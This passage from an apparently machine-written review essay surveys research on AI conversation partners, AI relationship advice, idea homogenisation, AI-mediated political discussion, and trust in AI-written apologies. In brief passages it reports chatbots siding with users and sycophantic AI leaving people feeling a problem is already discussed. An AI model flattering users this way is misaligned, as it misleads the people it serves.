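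The AI group did better on the content of the consultation (what they covered) but about the same on process (how they conducted it). They also fitted slightly more practice sessions into the two hours. An AI patient may therefore be particularly good for learning what to ask, since students can practice the questions repeatedly.

It is still unclear how much of this carries over to the clinic. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of research on dental education, found no study that followed learners from practicing with AI to treating real patients.

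### Learning to speak a language

Practice with a machine has a longer record in language teaching. *Dialogue systems for language learning* (2022), a meta-analysis by Bibauw and colleagues, combined the results of 17 studies. Learners who practised with a dialogue system improved their language skills by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. Most of these systems were much cruder than today's chatbots, so newer ones may well do better.

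Language learners have more to gain from a patient partner than most people do. They often stay silent because they are embarrassed by their mistakes, and they need a lot of repetition. But a talkative AI can take up their speaking time, as it did with the students of German in Scheinberg's study.

Ying Xu and colleagues studied children who were still learning their first language. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (2021), either a smart speaker or an adult told each of 90 children aged three to six a story, asked questions along the way, and responded to the answers. The children understood the story equally well with either one. A 2022 follow-up with 117 children found that such questions improved understanding whether a machine or a person asked them.

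The children spoke differently, though. Those who talked with the smart speaker pronounced their answers more clearly, perhaps because they expected it to mishear them. Those who talked with an adult said more, used more varied words and kept closer to the topic. So the adult was better at getting children to talk, which matters most for learning to converse. A parent can also follow a child who changes the subject. If the story is about a lost dog and the child starts talking about Grandma's dog, the parent knows that dog and can ask about it.

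### Asking AI how to handle people

Most people who ask AI for help with a relationship describe the problem to a chatbot and ask what to do, rather than use a training system. Wan and Hwang (*From Content to Strategy*, 2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had used AI in this way. When dealing with people close to them, they usually wanted ideas and an explanation of what the other person might be thinking, but preferred to find the words themselves.

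One woman had lost all her money in a scam, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. The AI suggested they were probably worried. She later explained to them how she had felt, and says she has told them more about her life since. A man who had never been good at picking up hints kept asking AI what to do next with a woman he liked. They are now together, and he credits the AI.

About half of the participants thought AI had made little or no difference to their relationships, and about half thought it had helped. Those who thought it had helped tended to use it less over time. Some felt they had learned enough to manage alone, and others were wary of depending on it. Those who saw little effect mostly wanted to keep using it, often because it calmed them down or made them less harsh in the moment.

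If people use AI less because they have learned from it, that is the opposite of deskilling. But some of them may simply need less advice, as a man who has been asking how to win someone over has less to ask once they are a couple. Wan and Hwang also relied on people's own accounts and didn't interview their parents or partners. Not everyone felt they had learned something lasting. The woman who had been scammed wondered about her improved manner: "if I stop using it, will I still be like that?"

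Most participants said they valued AI as a neutral judge because friends and family always took their side. But in Cheng's comparison, chatbots sided with users more often than strangers did. A chatbot may seem neutral because it mentions the other person's view before agreeing with the user.

### From a patient partner to an impatient one

The main doubt is whether the skill transfers to ordinary conversation. A simulated partner waits while the user composes a reply, reads every word and stays on the subject, whereas a sister may interrupt, bring up something from ten years ago or start crying. Someone who has practised only by typing hasn't learned to keep to their point when another person talks over them. The psychotherapy students noticed similar gaps. About half wanted feedback on how they sounded, and 17 of the 25 wanted to hear how the patient had experienced the session.

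People could also learn to meet the software's standard for good conversation, which can differ from other people's. Noora marked "Sorry to hear that. Me too." as wrong because the speaker had turned to their own feelings, but the human raters thought it was fine. One participant in Shaikh and colleagues' trial thought that people who try out a technique from a book "end up sounding like brainwashed robots", though this participant had only watched the video and read the summary.

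But AI can be designed to be less patient. The simulated opponent in Rehearsal makes threats, and the simulated patients for counsellors resist advice and are reluctant to open up. Designers could also make a voice partner interrupt or seem to lose interest. In the trials where people talked with a human partner after practising, some of what they had practised carried over, at least when the conversation was similar and the other person listened to them fairly.

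For many people, the hard part is starting the conversation. Rehearsing with AI could give them the nerve to start it, or it could become a substitute. Ibrahim and colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic AI can leave people feeling that they have already discussed a problem enough. The training trials can't show how often people avoid the real conversation, because the researchers arranged it for them. The woman with the Christmas row has to ring her sister herself, and after five successful rehearsals she may feel so much better that she puts off the call.

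This matters most for teenagers. In the survey De Freitas cites, about a third of American teenagers had taken something serious to an AI companion instead of a person, and 18% had used companions to practise social interactions.

Companion apps are also very different from the systems in the trials. A teenager who practises asking someone out with a simulated admirer gets a partner designed to keep the user chatting, and usually no coach. The novice counsellors' loss of empathy suggests that this kind of practice could teach the wrong lessons. For example, a boy whose app praises every joke may tell more jokes at school without having learned to notice when nobody laughs.

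Still, time with an AI companion doesn't always make young people withdraw. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students who received a companion designed to support well-being became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. These results describe how the students felt, so they don't show whether the students talked to more people on campus.

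## Whether AI gives people more to talk about

Rehearsal prepares people for conversations they know they need to have. At a dinner or on a long drive, the difficulty may be finding anything to say, and a knowledgeable AI might help with that too. The argument has three steps, and each of them could fail:

1. People use AI to follow interests that nobody around them shares. For this to happen, they have to be curious about more than the task in hand.
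2. They learn things worth telling. What they learn has to be true, stay with them, and be new to the listener.
3. They bring these things to other people. They need someone to tell, and enough sense of the listener to know when to stop.

The complete argument is hard to find in print. A column in the Marina Times, a local newspaper, comes close, describing AI as a bridge between people and a catalyst for real conversation. But the columnist's main reason is that a chatbot is a good place to put thoughts into words without pressure, not that it gives people new things to discuss.

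Suppose a man notices a bright point of light near the moon and asks a chatbot what it is. The chatbot tells him it is probably Jupiter, and that he could see four of its moons through binoculars. Within a month he has also asked about comets, eclipses and why Pluto is no longer a planet.

If this goes well, he takes the binoculars to his sister's barbecue and passes them round. His niece asks why the moons are in a line, and a neighbour remembers a telescope in the attic. If it goes badly, he never finds out about the telescope, because he asked the chatbot what the light was instead of asking the neighbour. At the barbecue he explains orbits for twenty minutes to people who have nothing to add, and he doesn't notice that they're bored because he is used to talking to a chatbot, which never looks bored.

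### What people ask about

Seeking information is one of the main uses of ChatGPT, and it could give people more to talk about, depending on what they look up. When Zhao and colleagues sorted their participants' conversations, they included searches for things to buy in this category, and these may not give people much to talk about with others.

Children seem more adventurous. In *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (2024), seven-year-olds asked ChatGPT how hard a coyote bites, whether there could be a ninth planet and which planet people would find next. Children who tested AI toys in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) asked about the largest dinosaur and 16 × 17, but also about the toy itself, including its favourite food and whether it had a crush.

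*Ask Me Anything* (2025) describes 63 pupils using a chatbot made for their age group. Most asked between one and three questions, but one first-grader asked 21. Dinosaurs were the most popular subject, followed by sneakers, and a child can usually find a classmate who wants to talk about either. The argument that AI gives people more to talk about applies better to the first-grader, who might have more questions than a parent has the patience to answer.

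Researchers arranged all these sessions, so they don't show what children ask at home or what happens afterwards. When a child asks a parent about a ninth planet, the parent may say "I don't know, let's find out", and a chatbot makes that conversation unnecessary. But a good answer can make a child more curious, and she may tell her father that astronomers are still looking for one.

### Whether everyone ends up with the same ideas

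Contractor and Reyes's essay trial suggests that people can remember what they learn from AI for at least a week. It is less certain that this knowledge will be new to their friends, who may have asked the same chatbot.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this with fiction in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest wrote without AI. Six hundred readers, who didn't know who had used AI, rated stories by people who could request up to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI.

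The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to represent each story's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared each list with the average of the others. Access to AI ideas raised similarity by about a tenth of the range found among stories written without AI.

The people who gained most had scored low on a creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. If the same is true of conversation, AI would most help people who struggle to think of anything to say, but it would also make what they say less distinctive.

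How people use AI matters too. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people for metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a very boring class. Some worked alone, some saw five metaphors from AI before writing, and some thought of their own metaphor and then got AI's help to explain it. The table shows how similar the metaphors in each group were; higher scores mean less variety.

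| | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain people's own metaphors | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI's suggestions reduced variety among both native and non-native speakers, and the extra variety that non-native speakers had contributed was no longer detectable. When people came up with their own metaphors, variety hardly changed, although their explanations became more alike. But raters found the metaphors more apt and better explained when AI had suggested ideas, so individuals have a reason to use AI in the way that makes the group's ideas less varied.

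The strongest evidence that AI's suggestions don't always give people more to talk about comes from *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026). One task was to explain why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. In the paper's examples, people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. All three of the AI's examples involved dark matter.

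When Nguyen's participants received ideas from AI but had to write the answers themselves, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, though their stories were slightly less varied. Dong and Yakura's participants saw finished metaphors that they could adopt, which may explain some of the difference between the two teams' results. The teams also used different AI models and tasks.

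Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for how variety changes as more people use AI:

variety = (1 − *x*)² × *P* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*

Here *x* is the share of people who use AI. *P* is the average difference between two unaided answers, *A* between two AI-assisted answers, and *M* between one of each. Suppose *P* is 0.60, *A* is 0.56 and *M* is 0.66. Variety is 0.60 if nobody uses AI and 0.56 if everybody does, but 0.62 if half do, because many pairs then consist of one user and one non-user.

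Several of the team's results peaked in this way when the AI drew on five different models and a range of personas. The man with the binoculars may therefore be more interesting to a neighbour who has never asked a chatbot about space than to one who asks it every night. However, Nguyen and colleagues simulated the uptake of AI, by mixing answers from people who had used it with answers from people who hadn't, rather than observing it.

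All these experiments gave people the same tasks, which makes overlap more likely than in ordinary life. Two friends who both ask about Jupiter may get much the same answer, but if one asks about Jupiter and the other about medieval bread, they'll have plenty to tell each other. The risk of overlap is greater when everyone asks about the same thing, such as what to make of this morning's news or where to go on holiday.

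### From the chatbot to other people

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people talk with each other about what they learn from AI. In Zhao's experiment, a few people took their questions to friends and colleagues once they had no AI, but the researchers didn't measure what participants talked about.

Interests that people follow alone can also leave them with less in common. Colleagues who watched the same match can all talk about it on Monday, whereas the one who has been reading about comets may have to explain the subject to the others. A library book about comets could have the same effect, but a keen beginner would eventually have needed to find another enthusiast, because a book can't answer follow-up questions. Someone who can ask a chatbot instead could go on for years without meeting another enthusiast.

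Researchers could test this with pairs of flatmates. In some pairs, one flatmate would spend 15 minutes a day for a month on a new interest, using a chatbot. In others, one flatmate would do the same with books and podcasts, and a third group of pairs would carry on as usual. If both flatmates agreed, a device like the one in Pfeifer and Mehl's studies could record snippets of their conversations. The researchers would count the new subjects that came up, the questions the other flatmate asked about them, and the questions the learner asked in return. Each flatmate would also rate how interesting the other was to talk to.

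The comparison with books and podcasts matters because any new hobby gives people something to talk about. If AI broadens conversation, the chatbot group should raise more new subjects than the group with books, and their flatmates should want to hear more about those subjects. If AI mainly satisfies curiosity, the chatbot group should ask other people fewer questions.

### Help during the conversation

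Some systems supply material during a conversation instead of helping people learn it beforehand. The headset in *ChatAR* (2025) shows its wearer information about a subject that only the other person knows well. In a test, 16 people each had two-minute conversations with a wearer, with and without this help, and then gave their impressions. The wearer was always the same experimenter, who knew when the help was on and could have behaved differently, so this is a weak test of the system.

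*SocialMind* (2024) describes a similar assistant that draws on both people's interests, the other person's body language, the weather and the news. The assistant gives the user two or three short suggestions and an example sentence. *ChatMuse* (2026) extends the idea to small groups. One member wears a headset while the group spends about 15 minutes discussing a question such as where to go in the Caribbean.

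A prompt from a headset might help the wearer through an awkward silence, but reading it takes attention away from the speaker. If the headset suggests a question, the wearer may not understand the answer. Someone who has learned about a subject such as Jupiter can follow a conversation about it as it develops, and will still have that knowledge the next day.

The case for live suggestions is much stronger when people already have something to say but can't easily say it. *SocializeChat* (2025) gave 16 older Mandarin speakers with speech impairments a tool that suggests sentences based on their own memories. In conversations of about 15 minutes, they together covered 18 kinds of topic, including religion, money and politics.

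### Talking with people who disagree

People also run short of things to talk about because they avoid subjects that start arguments. One solution is to talk about something else. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) found that supporters of opposing American parties felt warmer towards the other party's voters, though not its politicians, after talking with one of those voters about what a perfect day would be like. The study didn't involve AI, but it suggests that a harmless shared subject, such as the moons of Jupiter, could help two neighbours who vote differently.

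AI can also help people talk about what they disagree on. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans for online chats about gun laws and paired people who disagreed. In some pairs, an AI regularly suggested three rewordings of a message to one person before they sent it. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. People could edit or ignore the suggestions, but they accepted one about two-thirds of the time.

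The suggestions helped the other person in the conversation most. People whose partner had received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on measures such as whether they had felt understood. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect their opponents' views, or about 6 points higher if the chat ran its full length. The people who got the suggestions didn't enjoy the conversation more, but they too became more willing to respect their opponents' views.

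People on both sides changed their views on guns no more than people in ordinary chats did, and the rewordings didn't change which aspects of the subject people discussed. So the AI improved how they talked about guns without giving them more to say. Argyle and colleagues found no sign of the effect when they contacted participants again almost three months later.

In a later experiment, reported in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary political messages and asked people in the United States and Britain to reply. Messages that gave reasons, had a better tone and showed willingness to compromise were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to get a high-quality reply. Again, people's political attitudes didn't change.

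Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used AI as a mediator instead. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. A group of about five people would consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
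2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members rank the leading statements and privately criticise the winner.
4. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank those.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so professionals might have done better.

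Groups also became less divided. Tessler's team measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits three to two scores 20. This gap grew by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set. People who only read and rated each other's opinions moved no closer together. But views also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

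These participants never talked to each other. The experiments show that AI can write a statement that a divided group will accept, which is useful for a citizens' assembly, but they give little evidence of how its members would get along socially. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later article about the system, leaves aside managing live discussion, such as making sure everyone gets a turn.

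Agreement may not be the right goal either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system built to produce consensus can conflict with people's freedom to work things out by talking. Some people may also avoid deliberations that involve AI. In a separate experiment described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were less willing to take part if AI would help run the deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

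*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) studied whether people keep talking to those who disagree with them when they are free to leave. Participants discussed a divisive topic online in groups of three or four. They had four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each one. Some received messages written by AI to argue firmly for the participant's own view. Others received AI-written messages that also took account of what the rest of the group thought.

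People who got the second kind of help sorted themselves less by opinion. The correlation between the views of people in the same group fell by 0.135, on a scale from −1 to 1. It barely changed among people without AI or among those whose AI pressed their own view. In a follow-up, Huq and colleagues simply told participants to acknowledge others' points and look for common ground, but this had no detectable effect. That group took part months after the others, so the comparison is less reliable.

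Both kinds of AI help led people to send more messages but write fewer themselves. Among people whose AI took account of the group, 37% of messages came from AI. Across both kinds of help, people made no changes to 96% of the suggestions they sent. The messages people wrote themselves also became more positive, so some of the friendlier tone was their own.

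## What people now expect of each other's messages

When AI writes part of a conversation, as it did in Huq's groups, readers may not know how much of a message came from the sender. This hardly matters for a message such as "the meeting has moved to four", but it matters more for an apology or a letter of condolence, because the reader also wants to know how the sender feels.

A condolence letter shows a widow that someone sat down, thought about her husband and struggled to find something to say, even though it rarely contains anything she didn't already know. According to signalling theory, which comes from economics, such evidence is more convincing when it requires more time, effort or discomfort from the sender. This is why a handwritten apology is usually more convincing than a text.

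AI can now write a good letter in half a minute, so a good letter is weaker evidence that the sender put effort into it. This can affect even senders who have never used AI, if their readers think they might have.

### One apology, read in two ways

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 280 Americans to imagine a message from a friend called John. In one version, John apologised because people at a meeting had criticised changes he had suggested to the participant's plan for a neighbourhood fair. His message ended, "I guess I messed up. Sorry again, and I hope we're cool." Some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the message. Other participants read a message in which John thanked them, boasted or blamed them. Everyone rated how warm John seemed, from 1 to 7.

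| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem much less warm when he apologised (*d* ≈ 1.3) or said thank you. It made no significant difference when he boasted or blamed.

An earlier experiment with 119 people helps explain why. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be to do so. The researchers combined the two ratings:

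score = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

For example, ratings of 9 and 3 give a score of 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of which kind of person sent it. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it.

Few readers took the label as a sign that John didn't care. When the researchers asked why he had used AI, about half the reasons readers gave were that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons reflected badly on his feelings towards them. He also seemed warmer when he apologised with AI than when he blamed them without it.

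In real life, John's friend would probably have only a suspicion. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, suggest a simple way to estimate its effect:

impression = (chance John wrote it × impression if he did) + (chance AI wrote it × impression if it did)

If the friend thought there was a one-in-five chance that John had used AI, the warmth rating would be 0.8 × 5.83 + 0.2 × 4.75, or about 5.6. John would lose about 0.2 points even if he had written every word himself.

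People may be more likely to doubt a kind message than a hostile one. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people questioned the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. This makes sense because people have more reason to fake gratitude than resentment.

### Suggested replies

AI-mediated communication includes much smaller kinds of help than writing a whole apology. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied smart replies, the short suggested answers that some email and messaging apps let people send with one tap. They had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. They randomly assigned each person to have smart replies or not, and no one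 could see whether their partner had them.

People who had smart replies available sent about 10% more messages per minute. Partners who received more of these replies found the sender more cooperative, felt closer to them, and wrote more positively in return. Because the researchers assigned the smart replies at random, this is good evidence that using them caused the improvement.

But people who *believed* that their partner had used a lot of smart replies found the partner less cooperative and more domineering, and felt less close to them. These beliefs were often wrong, so some people must have been judged less favorably for smart replies they hadn't used. The correlation between believed and actual use was only 0.22, which means that the beliefs explained about 5% of the variation in actual use.

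Whether suspicion caused the poor ratings is less clear. The researchers asked about smart replies after the conversation, so some people may have suspected a machine was involved because they had found their partner cold.

In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, those given gloomy suggestions had more negative conversations than those given Google's usual ones. However, Google's suggestions didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having none, so the evidence that smart replies cheer people up is weaker than the evidence that they save time.

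### How often people suspect AI, and whether they can tell

Most readers don't seem to think about AI unless something reminds them of it. Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you from a close friend or an application for a nanny's job. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, but the researchers told participants different things about them. The table shows participants' overall impressions of Alex as standardised scores, where zero is average.

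| What readers were told | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | +0.39 |
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI wrote it | +0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about how the email was written thought as well of Alex as those who were told that Alex had written it alone. Even when the researchers mentioned that Alex might have used AI, readers put the chance at only about one in five, judging by their ratings. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. On average, they guessed that only 34% of the people close to them had ever done so.

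Those answers date from November 2024, but Molnar reports a similar result in The Conversation, from two experiments that included an apology and involved more than 1,300 people. People who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than people who never used it. Zhu and Molnar think readers may consider it worse to accuse an honest friend than to be fooled by a lazy one, or may prefer not to suspect their friends.

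If readers did become suspicious, they might not know which messages to suspect. Zhu and Molnar cite studies from 2021 to 2024 in which people mostly couldn't distinguish AI text, including poems and news, from human text. A friend might do better, because they know how the sender usually writes. For example, someone whose brother only ever sends a few words at a time would notice if he sent several polished paragraphs about his feelings.

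Suspicion can also spread from one message to the next. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI-written apologies, describes two experiments by Cao and Li with about 1,100 people, mostly Chinese students. Participants imagined being a teacher who had received an apology or a thank-you letter. They found it less sincere if it showed signs of AI, and even less sincere if the signs were clearer.

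Participants who first watched a 90-second video about people using AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious, even of a second message that showed no sign of AI. In the thank-you experiment, this suspicion also made them less willing to return the kindness. The trust that Zhu and Molnar found may therefore depend on people not thinking about AI.

### Whether to admit to using AI

Senders who admit using AI usually lose some trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. According to Lee, trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

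This gives senders a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Suppose being exposed loses a sender twice as much trust as confessing. A sender who cares only about reputation then does better by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. The chance is probably much lower, since readers seldom suspect anything.

In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins asked 547 people to read a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, and then told them how its sender, "JT", had produced it. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

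| | JT alone | JT with AI's help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |

Participants said it was important for people to disclose AI use (5.4 out of 7), even though they trusted JT less when AI had written the text. These views are compatible, since people can want to know about AI use because it affects their trust, though Sahebi and colleagues call the combination a paradox.

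The same participants expected that learning of AI's help would barely change how they saw a text. They were right about the work email, where the difference between JT writing alone and JT writing with AI's help was not statistically significant, but wrong about the social media post, perhaps because they expected it to be more personal.

*Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people who directly compared open and secret AI use viewed open use more favourably. Senders may be comparing disclosure with never being found out, while readers compare it with being deceived.

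Disclosure can even raise trust when a text is meant to inform rather than to show that the writer cares about the reader. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues of research abstracts. Readers speculated about who had written an abstract if it had no statement about AI. A statement ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy.

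### Which messages people exempt

People seem to be developing different expectations about AI use depending on what a message is for. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools considered the tools acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people close to them. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies of nearly 4,000 British participants by Scott Claessens and colleagues. Participants thought much worse of someone who used AI for a love letter, an apology or wedding vows than of someone who used it for computer code or a daily schedule.

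Institutions face the same expectation. In 2023, Vanderbilt University apologised for a letter that ChatGPT had written, although the Prindle Institute (2023) found nothing insincere or objectionable in the letter's content.

Many people break the rule and feel bad about it. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes a "confession box" that the artist Olivia Tai set up in several American cities. One passer-by admitted having AI write a breakup text, and another admitted using it for every text to a boyfriend. Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour at Kennesaw State University, found in experiments that people felt guilty about using AI for personal messages whether or not they had used it before. They felt guilty mainly because it seemed dishonest.

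Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who worked with Tai, suggests that people thinking of having AI write their wedding vows ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling their partner. This test is a good guide to when undisclosed help amounts to deceit. A colleague won't feel cheated to learn that AI wrote a meeting summary, but a bride might if she learns that it wrote the vows she has treasured.

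The test also separates asking AI for advice from having it write the message. Most of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed said they would take it as a sign of effort if someone used AI to manage their relationship. One woman nearly cried when she found out her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her. A few disagreed, and one called it "taking a shortcut", although all of them had used AI for such advice themselves. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, similarly concludes that people object less to AI than to the sender handing over the effort.

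### Trying not to sound like AI

Some writers now try to show that they wrote something themselves. Klebanov reports that many academics avoid words associated with AI, as podcast speakers seem to have done with "delve", and that some students refuse to use AI and take pride in their own sentences. Newman thinks imperfections help make a personal message endearing. Khadpe's team suggest that a stumbling apology may repair a friendship better than an eloquent one, though they didn't test this.

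These signs work only while they are hard to fake. Klebanov also quotes advice on setting an AI tool to repeat itself less and sound more personal, and a user can just as easily ask it to add a typo. Avoiding certain words also doesn't help a careful writer who has always sounded a little formal.

Lee suggests that a detail only the sender would know is a better sign of thought. AI can write that a man was generous, but it can't mention that he once drove forty miles to return an umbrella unless somebody tells it. Including that detail shows that the sender has thought about him, even if AI wrote the sentences. Such details will be less convincing once AI can search years of a person's messages and photographs for them.

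### The case for people who struggle to write

Judging people's feelings by their prose was never entirely fair. A fluent writer can produce a graceful apology in five minutes without being very sorry. Someone who has dyslexia or is writing in their third language may work on one for an hour and still seem abrupt. If AI helps that person say what they mean, the reader gets a truer idea of how they feel.

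Claessens and Tai both think AI can be appropriate in such cases, including for couples who don't share a native language. A 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher, described by Lee and also by Zhu and Molnar, gives this view some support. When AI had helped to write a colleague's apology, people found it less authentic and were less willing to forgive. These effects weren't clear when the colleague had used AI only for something limited, such as translation or grammar. According to Lee, Glikson and Asscher think this was because the final wording stayed close to what the colleague had meant to say.

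Readers may be less generous when AI does more. In Claessens' studies, people judged users of AI harshly for personal messages even when the users gave good reasons, were honest about it and finished the task themselves. John's readers often assumed he had struggled to find the words, but they still thought him less warm. People with the best excuse for using AI could therefore be judged as harshly for admitting it as people who were just in a hurry.

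The fairness argument also doesn't apply to most users. In Zhu and Molnar's sample, people with professional or doctoral degrees had used AI for messages on about 3.0 of the previous 14 days, compared with 1.5 days for people without a college degree. Some of the gap may come from office jobs that involve a lot of email. But the gap still suggests that AI mostly helps people who could already write well, and may raise the standard that everyone else has to meet.

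### Confiding in chatbots

Norms about AI itself may be changing too. In *Tailored to you*, a study at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Afterwards, participants rated it more acceptable for people to turn to chatbots than they had before. Average ratings rose by 0.17 points for seeking advice, 0.45 for seeking care, 0.47 for seeking friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information.

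The researchers tested the effect of giving a chatbot information about its user. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in, and the control group's had neither. The control group ended up slightly more accepting of seeking advice than the other two, so this information doesn't explain the rise in acceptance.

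No group went without AI, so it is unclear how much of the change came from using it. People sometimes answer differently the second time they see a question. Because the researchers paid participants to talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day, participants may also have guessed that the researchers approved of it, or wanted to justify having done it. About a tenth of those who started dropped out, and they may have been the people who liked the idea least.

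A comparison group could have spent the same time writing about their relationships in a diary. If its members had become just as accepting of chatbots, the questions or the setting would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to repeat the survey months later, since the final one came straight after the last conversation.

Accepting that people confide in chatbots doesn't require thinking less of confiding in friends. But Akbulut and colleagues report that participants in two of the three groups, including the control group, became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary. Like the other results, this one is weakened by the lack of a group without AI.

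### Weaker norms or new conventions

People still seem to expect a personal message such as an apology to take effort, which is why they feel guilty when AI writes one for them and disappointed when they receive one it wrote. But they seem less willing than before to accept polished wording as proof of effort. They may have to show it in other ways, such as by visiting, calling or mentioning a shared memory.

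Claessens points out that people already send printed birthday cards and borrow poems for love notes. The recipient of a card knows that the sender didn't write the verse, but gives them credit for choosing it and remembering the date. Using AI could become just as ordinary. One in eight Britons have already used it for Christmas cards, according to TechRadar's *AI is even writing our Christmas cards now*. But unlike a printed verse, a message written by AI looks like the sender's own.

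The norm could weaken if suspicion became widespread. People who write their own apologies would then get little credit for it, and some would stop doing it. Khadpe's team fear that everyone will have to express more and more warmth to achieve the same effect. Zhu and Molnar's participants readily trusted an unexplained email, which suggests that neither change had happened by late 2024, but Cao and Li's experiments show how such a change could begin.

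People who like AI already penalise its use somewhat less, so the penalty may shrink as AI becomes more familiar. A smaller penalty alone wouldn't show whether the norm had survived. Readers might stop minding AI-written apologies because they had found other ways to tell who was sorry, or because they no longer expected anyone to take trouble over an apology. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to survey people repeatedly over several years, asking both whether they mind a friend using AI to apologise and what would convince them that the friend was sorry.
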